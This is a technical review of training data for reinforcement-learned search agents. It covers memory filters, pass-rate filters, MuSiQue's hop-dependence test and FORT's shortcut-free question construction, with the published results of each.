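Most of the evidence is indirect, and it is mixed. The best evidence that outcome-only training improves search comes from *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which compared an untrained model with four agents trained by reinforcement learning. A language model judged whether each set of search results was clear and sufficient, across 28,493 trajectories on seven datasets. The untrained model answered without ever finding clear and sufficient results in 63.1% of trajectories, compared with 35.3% for the trained agents and 22.6% for Search-R1, one of the four. Search-R1 also withheld an answer in 18.7% of trajectories despite having good evidence, so part of its improvement was reluctance to answer.

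The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they had no supporting evidence. If the 8.4% rate held for every answer given without good evidence, right answers of this kind would make up about 3% of all trajectories. Some of those answers had partial evidence, which probably made them right more often. Applying the 31.6% rate to all of them gives an upper limit of about 11%.

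Two features of this study make the agents look more careful than they would in training. Shao and colleagues removed questions that agents had answered correctly without searching, along with some that rewarded speculation, but ordinary training sets contain both. They also judged each set of results against the query that produced it rather than the whole question, so an agent that skipped the first hop and got a clear result for the second would count as having good evidence.

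In the same study, Shao and colleagues scored agents on how many of their reasoning steps were supported by the retrieved text. An untrained model with a few examples in its prompt scored 0.27, higher than any of the trained agents. Their conclusion that reinforcement learning fails to develop grounded reasoning seems too strong, because their rules label a step as ungrounded if it contains only a plan. For example, "I need to find out who founded the company" is labelled ungrounded, although it makes no claim that the text could support. Search-R1 scored 0.63 on steps that combined what it had found.

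In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou and colleagues judged that Search-R1's reasoning made proper use of the results just retrieved in 56.4% of cases on HotpotQA. The figure was only 23.6% for a version with an extra reward for correct formatting, though its accuracy was almost the same. Its trajectories often went straight to the next query without any text about the documents, so the model may have been ignoring them or using them without comment. These scores measure what a model writes down, which helps a person check its work, but they can't show how many answers came from memory.

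Only one of these measurements tracks a model throughout training. *FaithRL* (2026) reports the share of reasoning steps that the evidence strictly supported, which began at 51.4%. GRPO with an outcome reward did not meaningfully improve this share or obviously make it worse, while a reward for faithful steps raised it to 82.5%.

Answering from memory may also earn more reward as training goes on. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a model trained on trivia questions without a search engine, and rewarded for correct answers, gained 9.5 points of exact match on HotpotQA. It gained only 2.1 points on a second measure, Ex-Recall, so much of the improvement may have been in how it phrased its answers. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) gives stronger evidence that recall itself improves. It examined questions that a model had answered wrongly before training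 and was not trained on. Where the right answer had appeared in only 9 to 16 of 128 attempts, the trained model's default answer was right about 52% of the time. Neither experiment involved a search agent, so they show that the incentive to answer from memory can grow, but not that search agents do so more often as a result.

An experiment by Jin and colleagues shows that agents do give in when searching is useless. The team trained the same model with several search engines, one of which returned random passages. With that engine, the agent quickly stopped searching and still reached an average score of 24.1, compared with 43.0 for the agent that trained with the best engine. The scores on multi-hop datasets give a rough idea of how much reward is available without retrieval:

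| Dataset | Random passages | Best search engine |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| HotpotQA | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Bamboogle | 23.4 | 42.4 |
| MuSiQue | 5.8 | 19.6 |

Compared with an agent that uses the search engine well, one that ignores it can get about half the reward on HotpotQA, about 70% on 2WikiMultihopQA, and less than a third on MuSiQue. The agent that searches well may look up facts it could have recalled, so these figures don't measure the share of its correct answers that come from memory.

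The other engines had the opposite effect. With a weak word-matching engine, the agent learned to search more often, presumably because further queries sometimes found what the first had missed. With the best engine, it made a moderate number of searches. The outcome reward trained each agent to search about as much as was useful for answering correctly, as expected from the way advantages are calculated.

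Training can fail to teach an agent to search if it rarely searches at the start. Jin and colleagues trained a model specialized in reasoning, and it rarely called the search engine early in training. With few successful searches to reinforce, the model learned slowly under one algorithm and collapsed under another, GRPO, where it ended with an average score of 10.0.

### What happens on unfamiliar questions?

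The main worry about rewarding remembered answers is that the agent will search badly when it can't remember. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), for example, lists shortcut exploitation and tolerance of invented claims among the limitations of outcome rewards. The claim that these habits carry over to unfamiliar questions is largely inferred from how the reward works, and the measured harm is narrower.

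Jin and colleagues connected the agent that had trained on the old copy of Wikipedia to Google. Its score on Bamboogle rose from 42.4 to 56.0, and its score on a sample of short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark rose from 26.5 to 60.3. A better search engine would have done little for an agent that had learned mainly to recall answers. This agent had trained with only an outcome reward, on questions that often allow shortcuts, and it still made good use of results from a search engine it had not used in training.

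The damage from missing documents also seems to have been mostly limited to the datasets that supplied the training questions. Averaged across the four methods of Zhao and colleagues, training on the incomplete corpus lowered scores on those three datasets by 7.4 points for 2WikiMultihopQA and about 4.6 each for HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Scores fell by 3.0 points on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, and by 0.1 on PopQA, a set of single-hop questions. The agent hadn't practised on either of these two datasets, but the model may already know many of the facts they ask about, so they are a poor test of how well it searches when it can't rely on memory.

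Zhao and colleagues found that one search skill got worse with training. They took trajectories from trained agents, stopped at each search, and had the untrained model write the next query from the same history. They then compared the documents that the two queries retrieved. Queries from Search-R1, which was trained with an outcome reward, found 37.23% of the supporting documents on average, while the untrained model's found 41.73%. Search-R1's queries were less repetitive, though, with 4.20% of their results overlapping with earlier ones, compared with 7.87% for the untrained model's. The experiment used questions from the same datasets as the training set, so it can't show whether the gap would widen or close on facts the model had never learned.

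## Which questions should be removed from the training set?

A faulty search can earn reward only on some questions, so many developers try to remove those questions before training. Zhao and colleagues could find questions with missing evidence by checking whether the corpus contained each question's gold documents. It is harder to tell which questions a model might answer from memory, by guessing or with a single search, because that depends on the model and the search engine as well as the question.

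### Questions the model can answer from memory

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to search the live web. They worried that it would recall answers instead of learning to search, and would then fail on questions it had never seen. They therefore put each candidate question through a memory filter:

1. Ask the untrained model for a short answer, without search tools, ten times.
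2. Check whether any of the ten responses contains the reference answer.
3. If at least one does, remove the question.

If the model answered the bonobo question with "gorilla" nine times and "pygmy chimpanzee" once, the question would be removed. The final training set had 80,000 questions, three-quarters of them from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA.

Other teams use the same rule with different numbers of attempts. *SearchArt* (2026), a training recipe from Huawei Cloud, removes a question if any closed-book attempt answers it correctly, or sometimes gives it a lower priority instead. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from Amazon, made eight attempts per question and removed about a quarter of the questions.

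The share of questions lost to filtering depends heavily on the dataset. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a baseline that reasoned without retrieved text correctly answered 27.9% of a HotpotQA sample but only 7.4% of a MuSiQue sample. Those figures are for one attempt per question, so a filter that allows ten attempts would remove more questions.

### What ten attempts miss

Suppose the model has a fixed probability q of giving the right answer without searching, and its attempts are independent. The filter then removes the question with probability

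1 − (1 − q)^10.

The table compares this with what could happen in training if the agent attempts the question eight times and never finds useful evidence. The last column gives the chance that some attempts are right and others wrong, which is when the group changes the model's weights.

| Chance of a right answer without search (q) | Ten-attempt filter removes the question | Eight attempts give mixed results |
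|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 33.7% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 57.0% |
| 20% | 89.3% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 57.0% |

The filter works well on questions the model can usually answer without evidence and poorly on those it answers correctly only occasionally. When the chance of a correct answer without evidence (q) is 10%, the filter removes the question 65% of the time. When q is 5%, it keeps the question 60% of the time, and a group of eight attempts then has a 34% chance of containing at least one right answer without evidence. Zheng and colleagues used groups of 16, which raises that chance to 56%.

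With groups of eight, a question is most likely to pass the filter and then produce an unsupported right answer when q is about 7%. The chance of both happening is 21% the first time the question is used in training, and it grows if the question is used several times.

Ten wrong answers are therefore weak evidence that a model can't answer a question. They are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. A developer would need 59 attempts at each question to remove 95% of those with a q of 5%.

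By contrast, the filter removes almost all yes/no questions and questions that offer two names to choose from, whether or not the model knows the answers, because a model that guesses at random will get at least one of ten attempts right 99.9% of the time. A question does survive if the model makes the same wrong guess every time. Removing these questions has some benefit, because random guesses can earn reward in training too. But many of them are comparison questions, which were the better test of connecting facts in the 2019 audits, so the filter also removes useful practice.

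*RECON* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long contexts, uses a rule that removes fewer questions that models answer by lucky guess. Three models from two families try each question without the documents, with instructions to abstain if they can't determine the answer with confidence. The rule removes a question only if more than one model gives the right answer, and it removed 190 of 1,604 questions (11.8%). It suits a benchmark, where the aim is to remove what models already know, but is less suitable for training, because outcome-based training rewards a lucky guess as readily as knowledge.

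### Matching and prompting errors

Each of these filters has to recognize right answers. If it only searches the response for the text of the reference answer, it will accept "I don't know" when the reference answer is "no", because "know" contains "no". If the question is whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, it will accept any response that names both, whichever writer the response picks. These false matches remove questions that the model can't answer. The filter can also miss a right answer and keep a question that the model can answer, as when the model answers "dwarf chimpanzee" and the reference answer is "pygmy chimpanzee".

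A language model can judge the answers instead, but Chang and colleagues found that the judge they used for rewards sometimes gave the same answer different grades.

The prompt used for filtering also affects which questions are removed. Zheng and colleagues filtered questions by prompting for "a short answer", but the agent they trained had to reason before every action. Reasoning can help a model recall facts it only partly remembers, so the filter may underestimate what the agent can recall. Running the agent as usual with its tools disabled, as Chang and colleagues did, matches training more closely.

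### Questions that one search can answer

A memory filter doesn't detect single-hop shortcuts. If a small model can't name the founder of Kaiser Ventures from memory, the filter keeps the question, even though the agent can answer it with one query.

*SearchArt* applies a filter to questions written in the style of real users. A strong language model searches for the answer to each question, and *SearchArt* discards the question if one straightforward query can retrieve the supporting evidence, if it needs only a shallow search, or if repeated attempts produce different answers.

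This filter would remove the Kaiser Ventures question but probably not the bonobo question. Pasting the bonobo question into a search engine returns pages about Saint Barthélemy, so the question looks safe to keep, although searching for "endangered animal formerly called" might find the answer. The questions the filter catches therefore depend on how inventive the queries are, and a developer who switches to a better search engine would need to run it again. The filter can also remove questions that need two hops. For example, one query might return both the reserve's page and the bonobo page, but the agent would still need the first page to know that the second is relevant.

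Single-document filters are a stricter alternative. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a survey, write the requirement as two conditions on a question q,

χ(q) ≥ 2 and C(q) = 0,

where χ(q) ≥ 2 means that the answer depends on more than one document (or on recent information) and C(q) = 0 means that the model can't answer from memory alone. The survey describes filters that remove questions solvable from memory or with a single document. However, the two examples it gives, DeepResearcher and a system called SearchExpert, both test whether a question needs retrieval at all, not how many documents it needs.

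When choosing questions to train a search agent, it matters more whether one query can find the last document than whether that document contains the answer. Showing a model each gold document by itself, and dropping the question if any one is enough, would therefore remove too many questions. For example, most readers would answer "pygmy chimpanzee" given only the question and the bonobo page, so that question would be dropped. But an agent has to find the page first, and the intended way is to learn which animal lives in the reserve. The graduate students scored 82.06 F1 without the first gold paragraph, which suggests that this test would discard many bridge questions.

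### Questions with uniform results

Pass-rate filters are also common, and their main purpose is efficiency. *KARL* (2026), a recipe from Databricks, has the agent attempt each question eight times with its search tool and drops the question if all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong. The agent has little left to learn from questions it always gets right, and those it always gets wrong may be unsolvable, have a wrong reference answer or be too hard for now. Another model then checks the remaining questions for ambiguity and wrong reference answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies the same rule to 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue before sampling 5,000 training questions, and *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar filter that keeps tasks that are neither trivial nor too hard.

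Under GRPO, a question doesn't change the model's weights if all its sampled answers receive the same reward. Removing such questions saves computing time with almost no downside, but it doesn't stop the model from being rewarded for faulty searches. The remaining questions have mixed results, and on these the model can still be rewarded for guessing correctly or remembering the answer.

The last column of the table above also gives the chance that an eight-attempt pass-rate filter keeps a question when the agent never finds any evidence. If the agent has a 50% chance of guessing the answer, the memory filter removes the question 99.9% of the time, but the pass-rate filter keeps it 99.2% of the time.

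Zhao and colleagues' missing documents are a good test case for pass-rate filtering. A filter based on the same results as Search-R1's would have removed the questions that were always or never answered correctly, which were harmless, and kept all 866 questions that caused the harm. Those 866 would then have made up a larger share of the training set and appeared more often in a run of fixed length.

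Chang and colleagues use a narrower band of difficulty. After their memory filter, the agent attempted each question eight times with tools. It never solved 15.5% of them and always solved 31.4%. They kept only those it solved one, two or three times, which left about 2,200. These questions are hard but demonstrably solvable, and a rare success on them gets the most credit. In their groups of 16 attempts, ordinary GRPO gives a single right answer an advantage of +3.75, about 3.9 times that of a right answer in an evenly split group.

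They stopped dividing by the standard deviation because noisy grading could turn a small difference in partial credit into a huge advantage. Without that division, a right answer gets an advantage of 0.94 if it is the only one in its group, and 0.5 if half the group is right. This should also limit the effect of a lucky guess, though it doesn't remove it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still earn reward for a memorized answer if it also makes some incidental searches.

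### What is left after filtering

A memory filter raises the share of bad questions in the training set. A model will rarely match a wrong reference answer, so the filter nearly always keeps questions that have one. In Min and colleagues' sample of 100 bridge questions, four had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. If a memory filter removed half of the other 96 and none of these four, the share of bad questions would rise from 4% to 7.7%.

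Testing with tools helps identify questions to remove. In *SearchArt*, a model uses tools to retry the questions it failed without them. A stronger agent then attempts the questions that the first model solved at most half the time. If the stronger agent never reaches the reference answer, the team discards the question. This also removes some sound questions that were too hard for the stronger agent.

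Filtering can also change the mix of topics and question types. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) warn in *NeMo Data Designer*, which describes NVIDIA's software for generating training data, that discarding unsuitable examples can skew the rest. They advise developers to compare the mix before and after filtering and to correct it by choosing different starting material. Their own pipeline for search agents could skew the mix considerably, because it cut 50,000 starting points to 24,000 questions and then to about 7,000 usable trajectories. A memory filter will tend to remove questions about famous people and places and keep those about obscure ones. That probably makes the training set better for practising search, but the loss of comparison questions does not.

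Zheng and colleagues also used a language model to flag time-sensitive questions, such as who currently runs Apple, and removed them before applying the memory filter. This was reasonable, because stored reference answers go out of date. But it gives the agent less practice on the questions where a model's memory is most likely to mislead a user.

The strongest objection to memory filters is that an agent trained only on questions it can't answer from memory has no chance to learn that searching is sometimes unnecessary. Some developers deliberately keep the questions these filters would remove. Li and colleagues' method, IKEA, trains on a balanced mix of questions that the model can and can't answer from memory, and rewards correct answers more when they took fewer searches. *Smart-Searcher* also rewards the model for using internal knowledge.

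An agent that searches unnecessarily, for example for the capital of France, wastes a second or two, while one that wrongly trusts its memory gives a wrong answer. That favours filtering when accuracy matters most. A developer who pays for every search may prefer the mixed set, but some of the reward will then go to unsupported answers, including lucky ones.

### Filters go out of date

A filter that removes questions a model can answer from memory applies only to the model tested. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (ByteDance, 2025) took questions that Zheng's team had already collected and filtered, and filtered them again with a more capable model, Doubao-Seed-1.6. It removed every question that Doubao answered correctly in at least one of five direct attempts, and then those that Doubao always solved with a search tool, which left 17,000. Models can differ widely in how many questions they answer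 from memory. On the closed-book test in *LiveBrowseComp*, the best of six models answered more than twice as many questions as the worst.

The model also changes during training. *KARL* measured the change in pass rates by giving an agent 16 attempts at each question before and after one round of reinforcement learning. After the round, the agent solved 33.3% of the questions it had previously solved only some of the time on every attempt, and 37.2% of those it had never solved on some attempts. *KARL* therefore generates a new set of questions and filters it with the updated model before each round.

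Those attempts used a search tool, so they don't show that the agent's memory improved. But training can also improve recall. In the experiment from *Beyond Reasoning* described earlier, a model trained on questions it had answered correctly in 9 to 16 of 128 attempts later answered them correctly about half the time. At the original rates, between 26% and 48% of such questions would remain after a ten-attempt filter. *Smart-Searcher* trains the model to memorize the facts it retrieves, which would make a filter based on the original model obsolete.

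Repeating the filter during training would solve much of this problem. It would add little computation, because ten short answers without tools require far less than 16 full searches.

### Do the filters improve training?

None of these published experiments compares the same agent trained with and without a memory filter, or with and without a single-query filter. The existing comparisons all change something else.

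Zheng and colleagues' agent beat Search-R1 by 64.3% to 63.0% on HotpotQA and by 72.8% to 57.6% on Bamboogle, as judged by a language model. But it also had live web search, a different reward and different training questions. Another agent, *R1-Searcher* (2025), was trained with a local corpus and scored 65.6% on Bamboogle when it searched the web. Web access could therefore account for much of the gap on Bamboogle.

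*R1-Searcher* comes closer to testing the choice of questions. It compares two training sets under identical settings, one with difficult questions and one without, and the set with difficult questions produced a better model. Mixing datasets rather than using one raised average scores by up to 10.9%. However, a difficult question may still be answerable from memory. It can be difficult because it needs five searches or because the model only occasionally remembers the answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

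*DSPO* (2025) tested a filter that removes groups with uniform rewards during training. The full method scored 34.1% higher than Search-R1 in relative terms, but its average over seven datasets fell to 0.313 without the filter. The team attributes the fall to batches with too little signal for the algorithm to learn from. This is evidence that pass-rate filters help make training work, but not that they prevent faulty searches.

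Filtering trajectories may be more efficient than filtering questions. *SmartSearch* (2026) selected trajectories for imitation training before any reinforcement learning. Selecting for both query quality and answer correctness gave better results than selecting for correctness alone, with only 60% of the data.

The best evidence that removing questions can help is still Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which Search-R1 improved after they dropped the questions without evidence. Filtering out questions the model can answer from memory targets some of the same credit for faulty searches, but it also removes questions whose evidence the agent could have found. Search-R1 gained more from practice on such questions than from the removal of those without evidence.

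## Can questions be built so that every hop is needed?

Filters remove questions that reward faulty searches, but they also remove useful practice. Some researchers have instead tried to write questions that have no shortcuts. MuSiQue joined single-hop questions in pairs and used a model to test whether each pair needed both parts. FORT, a June 2026 method for questions about the open web, looked for the smallest set of clues that would reveal the answer.

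### Joining single-hop questions

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue from five existing collections of single-hop questions about Wikipedia. Two questions can form a pair if the second mentions the answer to the first. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so that question can be joined with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The answer to the combined question is Hifikepunye Pohamba.

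As with HotpotQA's weak distractors, though, a reader can often answer the second part of such a pair without the first.

To exclude pairs like this, the team set a condition on every question. Let q_i be one of its parts, a_i the answer to that part, and C the supplied paragraphs. Let q_i^(−j) be the same part with the answer to an earlier part j blanked out, and let M be a trained model. The question passes if

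M(q_i^(−j); C) ≠ a_i for every part i that depends on a part j, and

M(q_i; no paragraphs) ≠ a_i for every part i.

The first line means that the model can't answer a later part without the earlier answer. The second means that it can't answer any part without reading, but the team applied this only to the first part of each pair, partly because the first line had already removed some of the second parts.

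For M, they trained two copies of Longformer, a language model for long texts, and always tested them on questions they hadn't trained on. Each blanked second part came with its own paragraph and nine distractors. With F1 on a scale of 0 to 1, the rules were:

- Keep a first part if the two models' average F1 without paragraphs is below 0.5.
- Keep a second part if their average F1 with the blank is at most 0.25. Also keep it if the average is at most 0.75 and the models didn't identify the supporting paragraph perfectly.

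The last rule is lenient, because a pair can still pass with an average of 0.5, when one model answers exactly right and the other is completely wrong. The team set the thresholds after reading samples of the models' answers, and accepted some shortcuts to get a larger dataset. Even so, only 26.5% of second parts passed, compared with 74.5% of first parts.

The team then chained the surviving pairs into questions of two to four hops, and crowd workers rewrote them in natural English. Each question came with 20 paragraphs, including distractors that were gold paragraphs for other questions, so the relevant paragraphs were hard to pick out by style.

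A model can also score well by memorizing its training questions. A single-hop question could appear in up to 100 multi-hop questions, and the dataset's 24,814 questions share only 4,132 different final answers. The team therefore made sure that the training set shared no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph with the validation and test sets.

The table shows F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for humans and for reader models trained on 20,000 questions from each dataset. The disconnected-reasoning score comes from the team's 2020 test, which removes supporting facts.

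| Reader | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Sees the question but no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Sees the paragraphs but no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Crowd workers | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

Both safeguards mattered. Without the test that filtered out questions with needless first parts, a reader given one paragraph scored 59.2, nearly as high as the 60.6 of a reader given every paragraph. With the test, they scored 32.0 and 42.3. The comparison is imperfect because a language model, not people, wrote the questions for the unfiltered version. When the team split the questions into training and test sets at random, instead of keeping the facts in each set separate, the one-paragraph reader scored 85.1, and a reader that wasn't given the question scored 69.5.

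MuSiQue still allows some shortcuts. When the team repeated their tests on the finished validation set with newly trained models, only 79.0% of second parts still met the standard. Scores by number of hops are also evidence of shortcuts. A system that took the hops one at a time scored 57.9 on two-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions, while the reader that saw every paragraph and answered directly scored about 42 at every length. Longer chains make complete reasoning harder but don't affect shortcuts, so the direct reader was probably skipping hops.

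### Why the guarantee has weakened

MuSiQue's condition depends on the model used, Longformer, and the set of paragraphs it was given. Today's search agents can recall much more from training than Longformer could, and they choose which documents to retrieve.

*Hi-Q* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini scored 21.7 F1 and GPT-5 scored 37.6 when answering a sample of 1,000 MuSiQue questions closed-book. The 2021 reader that saw only the question scored 4.6, and even the one that saw a paragraph scored 32.0. When GPT-5 rewrote search queries, it also frequently supplied bridge entities that it had never retrieved. An agent that does this skips the first hop, although its log may show a sensible search for the second.

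Separating training facts from test facts doesn't help here, because the model learned these facts before it saw any MuSiQue question. As *LiveBrowseComp* points out, conventional contamination checks can't detect this kind of broad knowledge. The separation also covers only MuSiQue's own questions. Natural Questions is one of MuSiQue's five sources and half of the training mixture for agents like Search-R1, so some agents may have been trained on individual hops before being tested on the whole chain.

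The choice of distractors matters too. When Trivedi and colleagues took them from all of Wikipedia instead of from other questions' gold paragraphs, the one-paragraph reader's score rose from 32.0 to 41.7. A search agent gets no specially chosen distractors, only whatever the search engine returns, which may include a page that covers both hops.

The Namibia question shows how this can happen. In the test, the model saw "Who succeeded [blank]?", which nobody could answer. But the finished question fills the blank with "the first President of Namibia", and one search for that phrase could return a list of the country's presidents. An agent that answers from the list has a grounded answer and has done nothing wrong, but it has practised only one hop. The test missed this because it replaced the bridge entity with a blank and not with the description used in the finished question.

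*HopRefusalBench* (2026) checks the finished wording of each question. A language model counts a hop only if a clue in the question would force a solver to take it, regardless of how many hops the writer intended. This might catch the Namibia question, but only if the model accounts for the list of presidents, since the check involves no searching.

### The cheapest set of clues

Questions built from the open web often hide the names that an agent could search for. In *OpenSeeker*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2026) start from a web page, follow its links to other pages and write a question that should require several of those connections. They then replace specific names with vague descriptions. They keep the question if a strong model can't answer it from memory but can answer it when given the relevant content.

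The first check guards against questions that can be answered from memory and the second against broken questions, but neither tests for an easier route to the answer. This may explain why, in the diagnostics described earlier, the answers to OpenSeeker questions turned up so early in the search.

Deng and colleagues built FORT around the idea that the difficulty of a question depends on the cheapest set of clues that identifies the answer, and not on the number of hops the writer intended. As explained earlier, Q* is the smallest number of searches that can verify such a set. The full result is

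D ≥ Q* ≥ min max(M(P), d(P)), taken over all identifying sets of clues P.

D is the average number of searches that the best possible agent would need if it never used its memory or guessed. M(P) is the smallest number of searches that can confirm all the clues in P, ignoring the order in which the agent could run them. The depth, d(P), is the number of searches that must happen one after another because each needs a name or fact found in the one before.

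This holds because an agent of this kind can't stop until it has confirmed some identifying set of clues. It therefore needs at least as many searches as the set that takes the fewest to confirm. Confirming a set takes at least M(P) searches to cover its clues and at least d(P) to get through its longest chain.

A single identifying clue can bring Q* down to 1 however long the question is, as in the Kaiser Ventures question. But Q* is only a lower limit, and an agent may need far more searches, depending partly on how many candidates fit the clues. An agent that uses its memory can need fewer. No one can calculate Q* for a real question about the open web, because that would mean listing every candidate and every route. A question writer can use the theory to learn what to avoid, but not to confirm that a finished question is safe.

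### Four repairs to one question

The team's running example is a question about a botanist. The first draft, with made-up details, might be "Which botanist described a fern named after the Drakensberg, studied under Maria Holt, and was president of the Cape Fern Society in 2014?"

The draft contains names and numbers that an agent can search for directly. A query for the society's president in 2014 could return the answer at once. The writer therefore replaces them with descriptions. Maria Holt becomes an adviser who also supervised the discoverer of a certain orchid, the society becomes "a botanical society", and 2014 becomes a year whose digits sum to seven. The agent now has to identify the adviser before it can look through the adviser's students, which increases the depth.

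The fern clue is still too selective. If only one botanist named a fern after the Drakensberg, the agent can ignore the other clues. Changing "the Drakensberg" to "a mountain range" leaves more candidates, so the agent has to combine clues. Deng and colleagues prefer facts that are true but unremarkable. To describe Marie Curie, they would rather say that she worked at a university in France than that she won Nobel Prizes in two sciences.

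A single source may also confirm several clues. An obituary could mention the fern, the adviser and the presidency, so an agent that finds it can check all three at once. To avoid this, the question writer can take the clues from separate sources, or work out a fact that no single page is likely to contain. For example, showing that the adviser was 21 years older than the botanist requires two birth dates. The writer could also count the award winners in a film's cast, or find two performers who gave concerts at the same venue.

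Finally, a model may answer from memory. If the botanist is famous, better wording may not prevent this, so the remedy is to write a new question about somebody obscure. FORT takes rare entities from Wikidata, preferably ones without an English Wikipedia page, and drops any that have too little evidence on the web to support a question.

The new question might be "Which botanist described a fern named after a mountain range, had an adviser 21 years older who also supervised the discoverer of a certain orchid, and led a botanical society in a year whose digits sum to seven?"

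Even this may narrow the search more than it seems to, because only 2005, 2014 and 2023 have had digits that sum to seven since 1601. An agent that suspects a particular society has only three presidents to check.

### Testing each draft on a search agent

A writer can't foresee every route, so the last step in FORT is adversarial refinement, in which a strong search agent attempts each draft. The draft passes if the agent

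- answers correctly,
- uses at least a set minimum number of searches,
- doesn't come across the answer too early, and
- doesn't name the answer before it has found evidence.

If the agent finishes too quickly, the system looks for the clue that made this possible and weakens it. If the agent answers from memory, the system strengthens the evidence path or starts again from a different entity. If the agent fails, the system makes the clues more specific or removes ambiguous ones.

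One draft question asked for the director of a film released in the same year as an aviation incident. It described the aircraft as shot down by the Soviet Union and the flight as coming from a place with four runways, which identified the incident and therefore the year. It also gave the digit sum of the film's running time as 10, which narrowed the films from that year to one. The repaired version mentions only "a certain country during the Cold War" and an international airport, and gives the digit sum as a multiple of 5.

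Among drafts with shortcuts, such repairs raised the average number of searches from 33.9 to 82.7, and the answer first appeared after 31.4 rounds instead of 12.4. Repaired versions of drafts that the agent had failed to solve took 123.0 searches on average.

Like the filters, these repairs are tuned to the agent that the team used. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test, because the agent being trained attempts each question many times and could find routes that the first agent never tried.

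### What obscured clues cost

Of the safeguards the team tested separately, hiding names and numbers added the most difficulty. In a test with 3,000 questions per version, a search agent solved 64.2% of the full FORT questions. It solved 78.8% when the team didn't hide names and numbers, 72.0% when they used better-known entities, and 67.3% when they left out the derived facts. Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the questions are better, because an agent may fail when a question is unclear as well as when it needs more searching.

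Vague clues can fit more than one answer. One draft question described a politician whose party had its headquarters in "a certain European capital" and who held office in "a region". An unrelated person also fitted the description, so the system narrowed the first phrase to the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe and the second to a federated state.

Three annotators audited a sample of questions for such problems. Figures are percentages of questions.

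| Questions | Only one valid answer | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without repair | 94 | 92 |
| Had a shortcut, before repair | 96 | 98 |
| Had a shortcut, after repair | 92 | 92 |
| Agent had failed, before repair | 72 | 74 |
| Agent had failed, after repair | 90 | 88 |

Making clues vaguer to remove a shortcut added only two or three faulty questions per repaired group of 50. More than a quarter of the drafts the agent failed to solve had a second valid answer, so selecting the hardest drafts would bring in many faulty questions.

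Even after repair, 8% to 10% of the questions had more than one valid answer. The true share may be higher, because annotators can confirm a second answer only by finding it on the open web. In reinforcement learning, an agent that searched carefully and found a valid answer other than the reference answer would get no reward.

The questions are also unnatural. Somebody trying to remember a film is unlikely to know the digit sum of its running time but not its title. Training on such questions may partly teach an agent to solve riddles. BrowseComp also builds its questions by starting from an answer and working backwards to obscure clues, so a high score on it may not mean that an agent can answer the questions people ask in practice.

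### Did the better questions train a better agent?

The team trained an agent called FORT-Searcher from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, a model with about 30 billion parameters. The model learned to imitate existing trajectories through supervised fine-tuning and never received a reward for its own answers.

During testing, if the agent reached a limit of 200 or 300 turns without answering, the software could also clear the agent's history and give it the question again. The table compares the June 2026 results with those of two open models of similar size. The 59.2 is calculated from the other figures in its column.

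| Benchmark | FORT-Searcher, no restarts | FORT-Searcher, restarts | MiroThinker-1.7-mini | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 55.9 | 72.2 | 67.9 | 61.0 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 62.1 | 75.0 | 72.3 | 69.5 |
| xbench-DeepSearch-2505 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 77.4 |
| xbench-DeepSearch-2510 | 54.1 | 57.2 | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| Seal-0 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 48.2 | 41.4 |
| Average | 59.2 | 66.2 | 64.6 | 59.9 |

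The restarts added 16.3 points on BrowseComp, much more than FORT-Searcher's lead over either rival. Without the restarts, FORT-Searcher's average would be slightly below that of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. MiroThinker is probably the fairer comparison, since FORT-Searcher manages its history with a method from MiroThinker's developers. But none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the questions, because the models also differ in their original training and in the trajectories they learned from.

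In an appendix to a later version of the paper, Deng and colleagues describe a better-controlled experiment. They trained the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in the same way on three versions of the FORT questions, each time to imitate trajectories from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model scored 61.9 on BrowseComp when the questions had all the safeguards. It scored 58.1 when they lacked obscure entities, derived facts and cycles (closed loops of linked entities that let a writer describe each one without naming it), and 54.9 when they also lacked varied sources, generic facts and obscured clues.

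Since the teacher and the student stayed the same, the 7-point difference should come from the questions. Blocking shortcuts may explain the difference, but harder questions also produce longer trajectories, and the student may have benefited from seeing more searching.

Another experiment helps separate the two. The team trained a model on each of four sets of 12,000 examples. Three sets came from existing public datasets, averaging about 40, 85 and 140 searches, and the fourth came from FORT, also averaging about 140. Going from 40 to 140 searches in the public data raised the BrowseComp score from 47.1 to 49.5. Switching to FORT at the same length raised it to 52.9. However, the public data came from several projects, and its trajectories may have differed in other ways.

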